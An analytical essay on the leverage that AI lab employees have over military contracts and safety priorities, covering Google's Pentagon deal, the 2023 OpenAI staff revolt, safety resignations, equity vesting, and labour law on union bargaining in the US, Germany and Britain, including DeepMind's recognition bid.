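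Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Google signed at 4 p.m. the same day. Google amended an existing contract to give the Pentagon access through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to Google's models. The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

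In *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (Washington Examiner, 2026), a Google spokesperson explained the deal by saying that the company was proud to be one of many supporting national security, in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity and translation, and that it considered providing access to its commercial models on standard terms a responsible way to do so. The spokesperson added that Google still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that the company had "proudly worked with defense departments" since its earliest days.

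Lawyers who compared the published parts of the two contracts thought that Google's was the more permissive.

| Subject | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful use | Any lawful government purpose |
| Domestic mass surveillance | Appears to guarantee that the Pentagon will not use the models for certain kinds | States that the AI "should not be used for" it without appropriate oversight, but creates no enforceable duty |
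| Safety filters | No known duty to change them | Google must help adjust them when the government asks |

OpenAI's surveillance guarantee is the only term here that staff pressure might plausibly explain. After staff revolted, Altman promised to renegotiate, while Google, which faced less scrutiny, accepted weaker wording. But customers were in revolt too, and Altman had endorsed Anthropic's limits before the deal, so he may have wanted a surveillance clause anyway. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who made the comparison for Nolan, warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. Google repeated its employees' concerns about surveillance and weapons, but only in language that does not bind the Pentagon.

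### Why the same tactics stopped working

*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind researcher who said staff had never had very direct leverage, and that it had always come from "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that management gave up. In 2018 Google could end its staff's protests by giving up one contract. In 2026 the Pentagon had just shown that a company that refused might lose all its government business and be labeled a security risk, so employees would have had to put much more pressure on management to get the same result.

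The April letter put less pressure on Google than the Maven protest had. By early May it had about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the Maven total, at a company with nearly 200,000 employees. One researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal because management had never clearly announced it. Layoffs had also made people more cautious. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already signed. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements covering its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

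A Google director resigned in June, complaining that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). The DeepMind researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori resigned in October. These departures were spread over several months and came after Google had signed the Pentagon agreement, whereas the Maven resignations came together while the decision was still open. None has led to any reported change in the agreement.

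Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from ever criticising Google, but she spoke out anyway, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026). *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how she then helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. Future critics may find it easier to speak, though the military work continues.

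### Microsoft cuts off one military unit

Microsoft's employees had a partial success in 2025, to which journalists also contributed. A group called No Azure for Apartheid had been campaigning against sales of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to the Israeli military. O'Brien (2024) reports in *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* that Microsoft fired two of the group's members by phone in October 2024, hours after they held an unauthorised vigil at headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza.

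In May 2025, Microsoft published the results of a review it had ordered in response to concerns from employees and the public (Microsoft, 2025). It had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but it acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Protesters staged a sit-in at the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. On 25 September, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" some cloud storage and AI services for the unit.

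The protesters claimed credit for the suspension. Smith instead thanked The Guardian, saying that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaching its customer's privacy. Microsoft had good reason not to credit people who had just occupied its president's office, but the order of events supports his account. More than a year of internal protest had led only to a review that found nothing, while the suspension came within weeks of the newspaper's specific allegations. Employees may have contributed in another way, since The Guardian also drew on leaked Microsoft documents. The digital-rights group EFF credits the press, workers and civil society. Microsoft may also have had legal motives, because the data was on servers in the Netherlands and the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that the company feared regulatory trouble in Europe.

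Microsoft disabled only a small part of what it sold. In a Verge report copied by techyes, a spokesperson for the protesters said "the vast majority" of the contract was intact. The military unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon, much as the Pentagon had found other suppliers for Maven.

Some of the changes inside Microsoft may last longer. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes a new anonymous channel for staff to report misuse of its technology and stricter reviews before the company signs national-security contracts. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an internal investigation, and the defence ministry reportedly wants to renew its contract on a smaller scale.

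### Stopping a contract and starting a programme

Google left Maven by announcing that it would let the contract expire, which required no new budget, team or customer. A new programme, however, needs managers to approve money, staff and machines, and to approve them again at every budget review, so a single refusal can end it.

Employees can also agree more easily on what to oppose than on what to do instead. A petition against Maven could attract pacifists, people who distrusted the technology and people who feared for Google's reputation. The 4,000 people who signed it would presumably have given many different answers if asked what the Maven engineers should build instead. Miller notes that the April 2026 signatories proposed no alternative framework for defence work. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who spent two months trying to prevent the deal, did propose one, but he writes in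 *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that it was not evaluated.

Google employees who opposed Project Maven in 2018 wanted the company to drop a contract. Lab employees who want more compute for safety research are asking for a programme, which is probably harder to get than Maven makes it look.

General-purpose models have also made it harder to stop military work. Maven required Google's engineers to do work specific to the project, which they could decline. The Pentagon now uses the same Gemini models as Google's other customers, so an engineer who objects may have to stop improving Gemini altogether. The clause on safety filters could be an exception, because someone at Google would have to make the adjustments the government requests.

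### Promises to staff and promises to customers

Google could withdraw its weapons pledge by editing a web page. Its employees and the public, to whom it had made the pledge, could embarrass the company for breaking it but had no evident way to enforce it. Management kept the pledge for more than six years, when that meant giving up little, and dropped it when military work became more attractive. Embarrassment still mattered somewhat. Turner recounts that after the Pentagon deal, Hassabis insisted that the principles "haven't changed".

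Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021, bars both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies, Breese reports. If Google's staff persuaded management to cut off an Israeli military unit, the company would have to break the contract to do so. Microsoft was not part of Nimbus, and its standard terms of service prohibited mass surveillance, so it could suspend services to an Israeli military unit by enforcing terms the customer had already accepted.

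Employees therefore have the best chance of limiting a military contract before their company signs it, and a limit is more likely to last if someone outside management can enforce it. In May 2026, DeepMind staff in Britain who sought union recognition asked for the weapons pledge back and for an independent ethics body. Without such a body, management could delete the pledge again.

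## Scarce researchers and the threat to leave

The critics who resigned from Google in 2026 left one or two at a time and did not change its agreement with the Pentagon. In November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave together, and a day later the company announced the return of the chief executive its board had fired. So lab employees can overturn a major decision by threatening to quit. It is much less clear that they could win more safety work this way. The people who have left over safety have mostly changed little at their former companies.

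### When a threat to quit works

An employer whose team threatens to resign must weigh granting the team's demand against refusing and perhaps losing the team. Losing the team harms the employer much only if its members are hard to replace. A lab can find another good programmer fairly quickly, but few people have trained the largest models, and much of what they know comes from experience.

The researchers also have to resign together. Colleagues can usually cover for one researcher who resigns until a replacement arrives, but if a whole team resigns, nobody is left to do the work or train new people. The damage therefore grows faster than the number of people leaving.

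AI researchers who quit keep their knowledge but lose access to their employer's chips, so they also need another employer with a great deal of compute. During Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge asked Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, whether OpenAI could have made its technology powerful without substantial capital. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he answered that it was the difference between an ant and a cat, because "if there is no funding, there is no big computer".

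Finally, management has to believe the threat. It will be sceptical if the staff would lose a lot of money by leaving, or if they have threatened to leave before and stayed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 researchers are training a lab's next model. Losing one of them costs the lab $5 million in recruitment and a short delay. Losing all 20 at once delays the model by three months and costs $600 million, six times as much as 20 separate departures. If the team threatens to leave unless the lab meets a demand, and managers think there is a one-in-three chance that it will, refusing has an expected cost of $200 million. The lab would therefore save money by agreeing to extra testing that costs $50 million, but not by giving the team compute that would otherwise earn $1 billion, even if everyone were certain to leave after a refusal.

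Real managers would also worry that one concession will encourage other teams to make demands, and they might care about safety for its own sake. But even a completely believable threat is limited by how much the departures would hurt the company.

### The November 2023 letter

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman quit within hours. Jakub Pachocki, then head of research, and a handful of other researchers quit that night. These details come from GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. Musk's lawyers chose which documents to file, so the record is incomplete.

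By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter to the directors, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft. They would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman, according to the letter's text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

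With 97% of the staff on the list, the board had little hope of replacing them. Customers were already approaching Anthropic and other competitors in case OpenAI collapsed.

The staff also had an unusually good place to go. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its cloud computing, so it could offer the researchers chips as well as salaries. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared papers for a new subsidiary. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion, mostly to compensate employees for the OpenAI shares they would lose. That averages about $32 million per employee, though a few people held much of the equity. Siegler, citing The Information, writes that including Sutskever's vested stake would have raised the total to $29 billion.

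Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had his own reasons for making the offer, and said in a deposition that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to leave and "go to our competition". Salesforce's chief executive had publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay.

It is less clear whether the threat was credible. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* reports that several current and former employees later told Business Insider it was a bluff. One said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, which they considered the slowest of the big companies. Microsoft's offer was only verbal, and one employee doubted that the company would pay for lost equity. Some employees had felt pressure to sign. The directors seem to have doubted the threat too, since on Monday they were still prepared to test whether people would quit.

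But the staff would also have lost money by staying at an OpenAI without Altman. They had been about to sell some of their shares to outside investors at a valuation of $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged that sale "as good as dead" unless he came back. Leaving for Microsoft might therefore have cost them little more than staying, which would make their threat more credible.

On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) credits the threatened brain drain with ending the crisis, along with Nadella's job guarantee, which it says forced the board to give in. Investors were also exploring legal action. The staff letter probably mattered most, because without it Microsoft would have had only a few departing employees to hire and investors would have had less to fear. But the staff's threat to leave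 would have been much weaker without Microsoft's job offer.

The outcome was a compromise. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter, lost his board seat, as did Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Adam D'Angelo stayed, although the staff had demanded that every director leave. Altman returned without a board seat and accepted an investigation into his dismissal. Microsoft, which had no board seat, helped screen the new directors, and its chief technology officer strongly objected to one candidate Altman suggested.

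### A threat that restored a chief executive

The staff did not ask for any change in how OpenAI handled safety. They wanted their chief executive back and the directors gone.

Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that the old and new boards disagree about whether safety concerns led to the firing. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new directors got their seats because of how the revolt ended, so their summary isn't neutral. Trust and safety are also hard to separate here, because a board can't supervise safety if it can't rely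 on what its chief executive tells it.

Whatever the directors' motives, the revolt weakened a check on the company. OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to put its mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors' returns. Staff wrote in their letter that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", and they took this as proof that the directors were incompetent. But a board that would never let the company fail could not have put the mission ahead of investors when it mattered most.

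Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI during the revolt, later testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. But the new board added a mission committee and an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which may have helped later critics a little.

Staff would have found it much harder to win a safety demand with the same tactic. Restoring Altman protected the value of everyone's shares and had investors' support, so the board could agree to it without hurting the business. Moving a large share of compute to safety would probably reduce the value of those shares, at least for a time. Investors and some of the 747 signatories would then be more likely to side with management. Microsoft would also have had to be willing to spend $25 billion on people who wanted to do less profitable work.

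More than 1,300 lab employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing, which shows that many can agree about safety when signing carries little risk. Nobody yet knows how many would risk their jobs for such a demand.

### The founders of Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues. Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible lab ever since.

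OpenAI did not become more cautious after the Amodeis left. In 2022, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president, the goal employees mentioned most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told them that Microsoft's next investment depended on it. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch that November from screenshots on social media, though Altman maintained that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. OpenAI might have done the same if the Amodeis had stayed, since it needed the money either way, but they could at least have objected from senior positions inside the company.

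They did gain control over how a lab uses its compute, which they would not have had as employees. If the aim of a conversion plan is to decide what skilled people and machines work on, founding a new company is the most direct way to do that. But a new company needs investors, and a new lab adds to the competition that makes it harder for labs to be cautious. Hetzner reports that in 2023 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned that if OpenAI collapsed, its teams would scatter and competition would increase. The Amodeis' departure had already had that effect on a smaller scale.

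### The 2024 resignations at OpenAI

Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control, until they resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team. At the end of that year, managers told Campbell they would also dissolve her team, which prepared for more advanced AI.

OpenAI lost its safety teams only partly because their leaders quit. The company never fully delivered the compute it had promised the Superalignment team, so the team was already losing the argument over resources before its leaders left. They may have left because they had little influence, but their departure meant that nobody senior was responsible for requesting the compute.

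Other former employees continued the argument in public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, helped to organise an open letter and accused the company of "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that his only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The former employees may have been so vague partly because OpenAI had made them sign agreements not to criticise it. But OpenAI had already begun to withdraw those terms in May, before the open letter, after Vox reported on them.

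### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In February 2026, safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). A resignation from Anthropic that September reached a far larger audience. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on X on 8 September that neither company was acting responsibly. His thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

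Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected pressure to race to make it cut corners.

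Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of this and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (getting AI far more capable than people to do what people intend). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

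Dario Amodei replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Paddo complains that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. Management's answer to Coxon was unusually sympathetic, but there is no sign that his resignation itself moved any staff or compute. He had not asked for a change that specific, and he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" without saying what those should be. Because he had already resigned, Anthropic could not keep him by making a concession.

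His resignation worked better as publicity. Hubinger and Marks could have posted the same warnings on any other day, but presumably far fewer people would have seen them. Coxon was 27 and had been at Anthropic for four months, so critics could have dismissed him if people running its safety teams had not confirmed what he wrote. Researchers who leave and those who stay can evidently help each other, at least at a company that tolerates public criticism.

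### Do labs run out of critics?

If the most worried people keep leaving, as Hirschman feared, a lab should gradually fill with people who are comfortable with what it does. OpenAI looked like a good example by the end of 2024. In about a year it had lost two sceptical directors, its chief scientist and the leaders of its main long-term safety team.

Two years later, Curi described OpenAI's researchers as so outspoken that a source close to the Trump administration thought they had "neutered" the company in Washington. Pachocki, who had quit in support of Altman in 2023, was now chief scientist and was calling on the industry to slow down. The number of critics inside the company had recovered, probably because the models had become more alarming. The people who train the models see this first, whether or not they joined the lab to work on safety.

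New critics do not automatically get the positions of those who left. Toner and McCauley could vote to dismiss the chief executive, and Leike ran a team with its own claim on compute. A researcher who becomes worried in 2026 may have a large following on X but neither of those powers. A safety leader considering resignation should therefore ask who will inherit the job and whether the lab will keep it.

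### How shares hold people and free them

Labs pay much of their researchers' income in equity that vests, meaning employees gradually gain ownership of it as they stay. According to Sohail, a typical OpenAI equity package in 2023 was worth $2 million over four years, on top of a salary of at least $300,000. Someone who quit halfway through would have given up about $1 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that key employees each held equity units worth more than $10 million.

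A competitor can compensate a new recruit for the unvested shares they lose by leaving, but a university, charity or government institute usually can't. Those shares therefore discourage researchers from leaving AI development much more than from moving to another lab, where they may do the same work.

Coxon gave up all of his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, since none vest until an employee has stayed for six. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI at least as harshly.

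Once shares have vested and can be sold, they make it easier for researchers to leave. A researcher with several million dollars can afford to resign, or to risk dismissal by speaking out. Axios notes that other researchers who quit over safety, particularly at Google, had worked there for years and had presumably received their shares. According to Curi, the most sought-after researchers have also negotiated favourable vesting schedules. Competition for talent has therefore weakened labs' financial hold on the people they most want to keep.

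Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should make its staff more independent in this sense, because they no longer have to wait for the company to arrange share sales. They can also see daily what their remaining shares are worth, which may make them less keen on anything that would slow the company's growth.

Before May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to take back even the shares that people had already earned. It asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to a Vox investigation quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Those who refused risked losing vested equity. Some had only a week to decide, Gizmodo reports. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published leaked documents, signed by him and other senior executives,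 which suggested that he had known.

On 23 May, about a week after Vox's first report, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not do so. It dropped the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork and released most former staff from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

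Current staff had raised concerns too, but the speed of the change suggests press coverage forced it. OpenAI lost very little by it, since it had never used the power it gave up, and keeping the terms would have made it harder to recruit. The change did not move any compute to safety, but it has helped later critics. Coxon criticized OpenAI in 2026 while still holding its equity, which would have been much riskier under the old terms.

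### When AI does more of the research

All of this leverage depends on labs needing their researchers, and labs are trying to reduce that need. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for each human one means that agents already accounted for about three quarters of its research workdays in August 2026. An agent's workday may produce less than a person's, though, and people still directed the work.

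At this stage, automation could make some researchers' resignations more disruptive. If someone who directs several agents resigns, the lab loses that person's work and may also get less out of the agents until a colleague takes over. But one colleague can probably take over several people's agents, especially if the agents keep good records of their work. Researchers who mostly write code and run routine experiments are likely to lose their leverage first, while the few who decide which experiments are worth running are likely to keep theirs longer.

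OpenAI's board gave way in November 2023 when 747 people signed a letter threatening to leave. A similar letter would be much weaker if 50 people and a large number of AI agents could keep a lab running. Management would need to persuade only those 50 to stay, and it could offer each of them a great deal of money.

In the earlier illustration, a three-month delay cost the lab $600 million, so with a one-in-three chance of losing the team it was worth paying $50 million for extra testing. If agents and the remaining staff could cut the delay to two weeks, the loss would fall to about $100 million and the expected cost of refusing to about $33 million. The lab would then expect to save money by refusing the same request.

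Labs may also come to need their safety researchers less. According to Nolan, both OpenAI and Anthropic hope that more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. If such models are good at safety research, a lab could do more of it with fewer people, which would be welcome. But the lab would also have fewer people who understand the work well enough to object when something is wrong, and their threats to resign would matter less.

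Researchers who expect to become easier to replace have a reason to bargain soon, and to ask for commitments that someone else can enforce once the researchers no longer can.

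## What labour law and company ownership let employees decide

In the United States, Germany and Britain, many employers have to negotiate with their staff or at least consider their proposals, but none of these countries makes a company carry out its employees' plan for its products. A court could hold a lab to its safety promises if labour law gave employees a say in what their employer makes, and a board could do so if employees had enough votes to choose its members.

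### Where American employers can refuse to bargain

Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, an American employer must bargain with its employees' union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Both sides must negotiate in good faith, but neither has to agree to anything. The Supreme Court has had to decide which business decisions count as "conditions of employment".

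In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), the US Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer should have bargained with the union before replacing its unionised maintenance workers with a contractor's staff to save money. It ruled this way because the contractor's staff did the same work in the same plant, and the company had neither invested capital nor changed its basic operation. Justice Potter Stewart agreed but wanted to keep the ruling narrow. He wrote that employers need not bargain over decisions "which lie at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as investing in labour-saving machinery.

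The Court largely adopted his view in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning company had ended its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home in a dispute over fees and dismissed the 35 people who worked there. By seven votes to two, the justices held that it did not have to bargain over ending the contract, only over the effects on the workers, such as severance pay. Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion treats management decisions differently depending on how they affect jobs:

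- Advertising, finance and the type and design of products affect jobs only indirectly, so the employer can decide them alone.
- Work rules and the order of layoffs are almost entirely about the employment relationship, so the employer must bargain.
- Closing part of a business costs jobs but depends on whether that part is profitable. For decisions like this, the employer must bargain only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business.

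A union at an American lab could require management to negotiate over night shifts for a monitoring team. If the lab closed the team, the union could demand talks about severance and transfers, but probably not about the closure itself or the chips the team had been using. The union could still raise those subjects, and management could choose to discuss them. But under *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), neither side may make an agreement conditional on a subject that the law doesn't require them to negotiate.

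The Act also excludes the people with the most authority, including supervisors, who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees. An engineer who directs only AI agents should not count as a supervisor, since agents aren't employees, but the head of a research team often will. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers, who make company policy or have real discretion in carrying it out. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), it decided by five votes to four that a private university's professors were managers because they controlled the curriculum, grading and admissions standards. Justice Lewis Powell compared the university to an industrial company and wrote that the professors determined "the product to be produced".

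Researchers who use a conversion plan to ask for a say in a lab's direction keep their legal protection, but if they won real control over which projects get compute, they would start to resemble Yeshiva's professors. Powell added that professionals are not managers merely because they use judgement in their own work, so most engineers at a lab are probably still protected. Those most likely to fall outside the Act are the senior researchers whose departure would hurt a lab most.

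Employees without a union have some protection when they act together for "mutual aid or protection". But in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court warned that a cause can be too remote from their interests as employees to be protected. A joint letter about exhaustion on the safety team would be covered, but one about the danger a model poses to the public might not be. This is a problem for lab staff whose main complaint is that danger.

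Few people in the industry can test these rules. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) cites official figures showing that 3.7% of Americans in computing and mathematical occupations are unionised, compared with 10% in other industries.

### Germany gives employees a right to an answer

German law comes closest to giving a conversion plan official status. In any workplace with at least five permanent employees, staff can elect a works council, which is separate from the unions and represents everyone except senior executives. Section 92a of the Works Constitution Act, which parliament added in 2001, lets the council propose ways to secure and promote employment. The proposals can cover retraining, new ways of organising work, and alternatives to the company's production and investment programme. The employer must discuss them with the council. If the employer considers them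 unsuitable, it must give reasons, in writing if the workplace has more than 100 employees.

The Lucas stewards' committee had no official standing, so they would have benefited from the duty to discuss under section 92a. But they did get a written refusal with reasons, and their plan could have ended the same way under section 92a. A German works council that disagrees with the employer on matters such as the scheduling of working hours can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which can impose a settlement, but the council cannot do this with a proposal under section 92a.

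The section is also about jobs, so if a lab planned to replace engineers with AI agents, a works council could propose retraining them as safety testers. A proposal to slow down a dangerous project would be harder to fit under the section unless it also protected employment. The leading Western labs have their headquarters and most of their research outside Germany. A council at a German office could present its plan to the local employer, but that employer doesn't decide how the parent company uses its chips.

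In most companies with over 2,000 employees in Germany, staff have a further and possibly more valuable right to elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the executives. Shareholders still have the advantage because their side can choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that a seat on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, might restore some of the staff's leverage, but neither American nor British law entitles them to one.

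### Britain: pay, hours and holidays

A British employer can agree to bargain with a union over almost anything. The general legal definition of collective bargaining includes discipline, dismissals and the allocation of work between groups of employees. But when an employer refuses to recognise a union and the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent tribunal, orders it to, the only compulsory subjects are "pay, hours and holidays", though the two sides can agree to add others.

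The Court of Appeal's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017) deals with how much the words "pay, hours and holidays" cover. The Central Arbitration Committee had ordered the airline Jet2 to recognise the pilots' union, which then proposed a complete system for drawing up rosters, including a joint committee to monitor it. Jet2 refused to discuss most of the proposal, arguing that the law covered only proposals that would give individual pilots enforceable rights. A High Court judge agreed, but the Court of Appeal did not. The test is whether a proposal relates to pay, hours or holidays, as Old Square Chambers' *Judgment handed down in BALPA v Jet2.com Ltd by Court of Appeal* (2017) explains.

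That reading favours unions within the three subjects but does not add a fourth. The judges also did not decide whether a share scheme counts as pay, because the appeal was about rosters. That question matters to AI researchers, who receive much of their income in shares.

### The DeepMind application

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are now testing this system. They started organising in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. By 5 May 2026, the Communication Workers Union had balloted its members at DeepMind, and 98% of those who voted backed a bid for recognition. Nolan points out that this was not a vote of all staff, and the union has not published its membership there, so it is hard to judge support across the office from this figure.

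The members asked Google to recognise their union and a second one, Unite, for about 1,000 people. They wanted Google to:

- stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI;
- restore the promise not to develop weapons or surveillance tools;
- set up an independent body to oversee ethics;
- let individuals refuse to work on a project on moral grounds.

Google had ten working days to reply and rejected the request on 19 May. A spokesperson said that it had declined "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The law could force Google to bargain over those subjects, but they include nothing the staff had asked for. Google offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*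 (2026) explains that this started a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the parties could extend.

After the talks failed, the two unions applied to the CAC on 12 November to trigger a ballot, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union complained that management had sent human-resources staff, who treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees who wanted a union and those who didn't.

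The committee had announced no decision by the start of December, and on 1 December Steinhorn still described the vote as yet to come. According to the CAC's guide *Statutory Recognition*, the committee has ten working days to decide whether to accept an application, which would have run out around 26 November, but it can extend the period. If it accepts, it can take another 30 working days to settle which employees the union would represent, and arranging and holding a ballot can take 30 more. Without further extensions, DeepMind's staff could vote as late as February 2027.

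Winning recognition has become easier. The unions need only 10% of the staff in question, or about 100 people, as members to get their application accepted. If most of the staff belong to the unions, the committee will normally order recognition without a ballot. Otherwise the unions need a majority of those who vote. Under the original procedure, as Eurofound describes it, they also needed the support of 40% of everyone eligible. If 300 of 1,000 employees voted and 160 said yes, the unions would win now but would have fallen 240 votes short under the old rule. The organisers hope that more than half of the staff will vote anyway, presumably because management could easily dismiss a union that 160 people had chosen.

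If the unions lost, they could not apply again for substantially the same group for three years. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they wanted to unionise before companies could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable, and AI may have made them replaceable by the end of that wait. The process can also take a long time. The Communication Workers Union applied for recognition at a single Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the CAC rejected its claim more than a year later in its *Recognition Decision* (2026).

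A rival union could block the organisers' application by submitting its own. In early November Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices under a new workplace access law, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). If two unions apply separately for overlapping groups and each has 10% of the staff as members, the committee has to reject both applications. Nothing suggests that Prospect plans to apply, but the organisers have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

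### What recognition would oblige Google to discuss

No tribunal has yet applied these rules to an AI lab. The table gives the most likely results if the CAC orders Google to recognise the unions and Google refuses to add any subjects. It includes some of the staff's demands and some that a conversion plan might contain.

| Proposal | Would Google have to negotiate? |
|---|---|
| Extra pay and rest for people who monitor models overnight | Yes |
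| Retraining engineers for safety work | No, but it might have to consult the unions about training |
| A right to refuse projects on moral grounds | Probably not, though the unions could ask that nobody lose pay for refusing |
| A restored weapons pledge | No |
| An independent ethics body | No |
| A larger share of compute for safety | No |

According to Steinhorn, whose account relies on supporters of the union, DeepMind's management argues that staff can legally negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. Under current law, management is probably right. The CAC can specify a bargaining procedure, and a court can order Google to follow it, but nobody can order Google to agree to anything.

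Recognition could still help indirectly with the other demands. A recognised union meets management regularly, and the two sides can agree to discuss other subjects. Google might rather discuss an ethics body with the unions than have another public row about it. Once the committee accepts an application, the employer is also barred from dismissing or threatening people to influence the outcome, which makes it safer to organise openly.

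The unions could also call a strike, since British law does not require them to be recognised first. According to Nolan, the campaign has discussed "research strikes", in which employees would stop work on core products such as Gemini. A strike is lawful only if it is about a trade dispute, which must mainly concern matters such as employment terms or the allocation of work. A strike over Google's foreign customers might fail that test.

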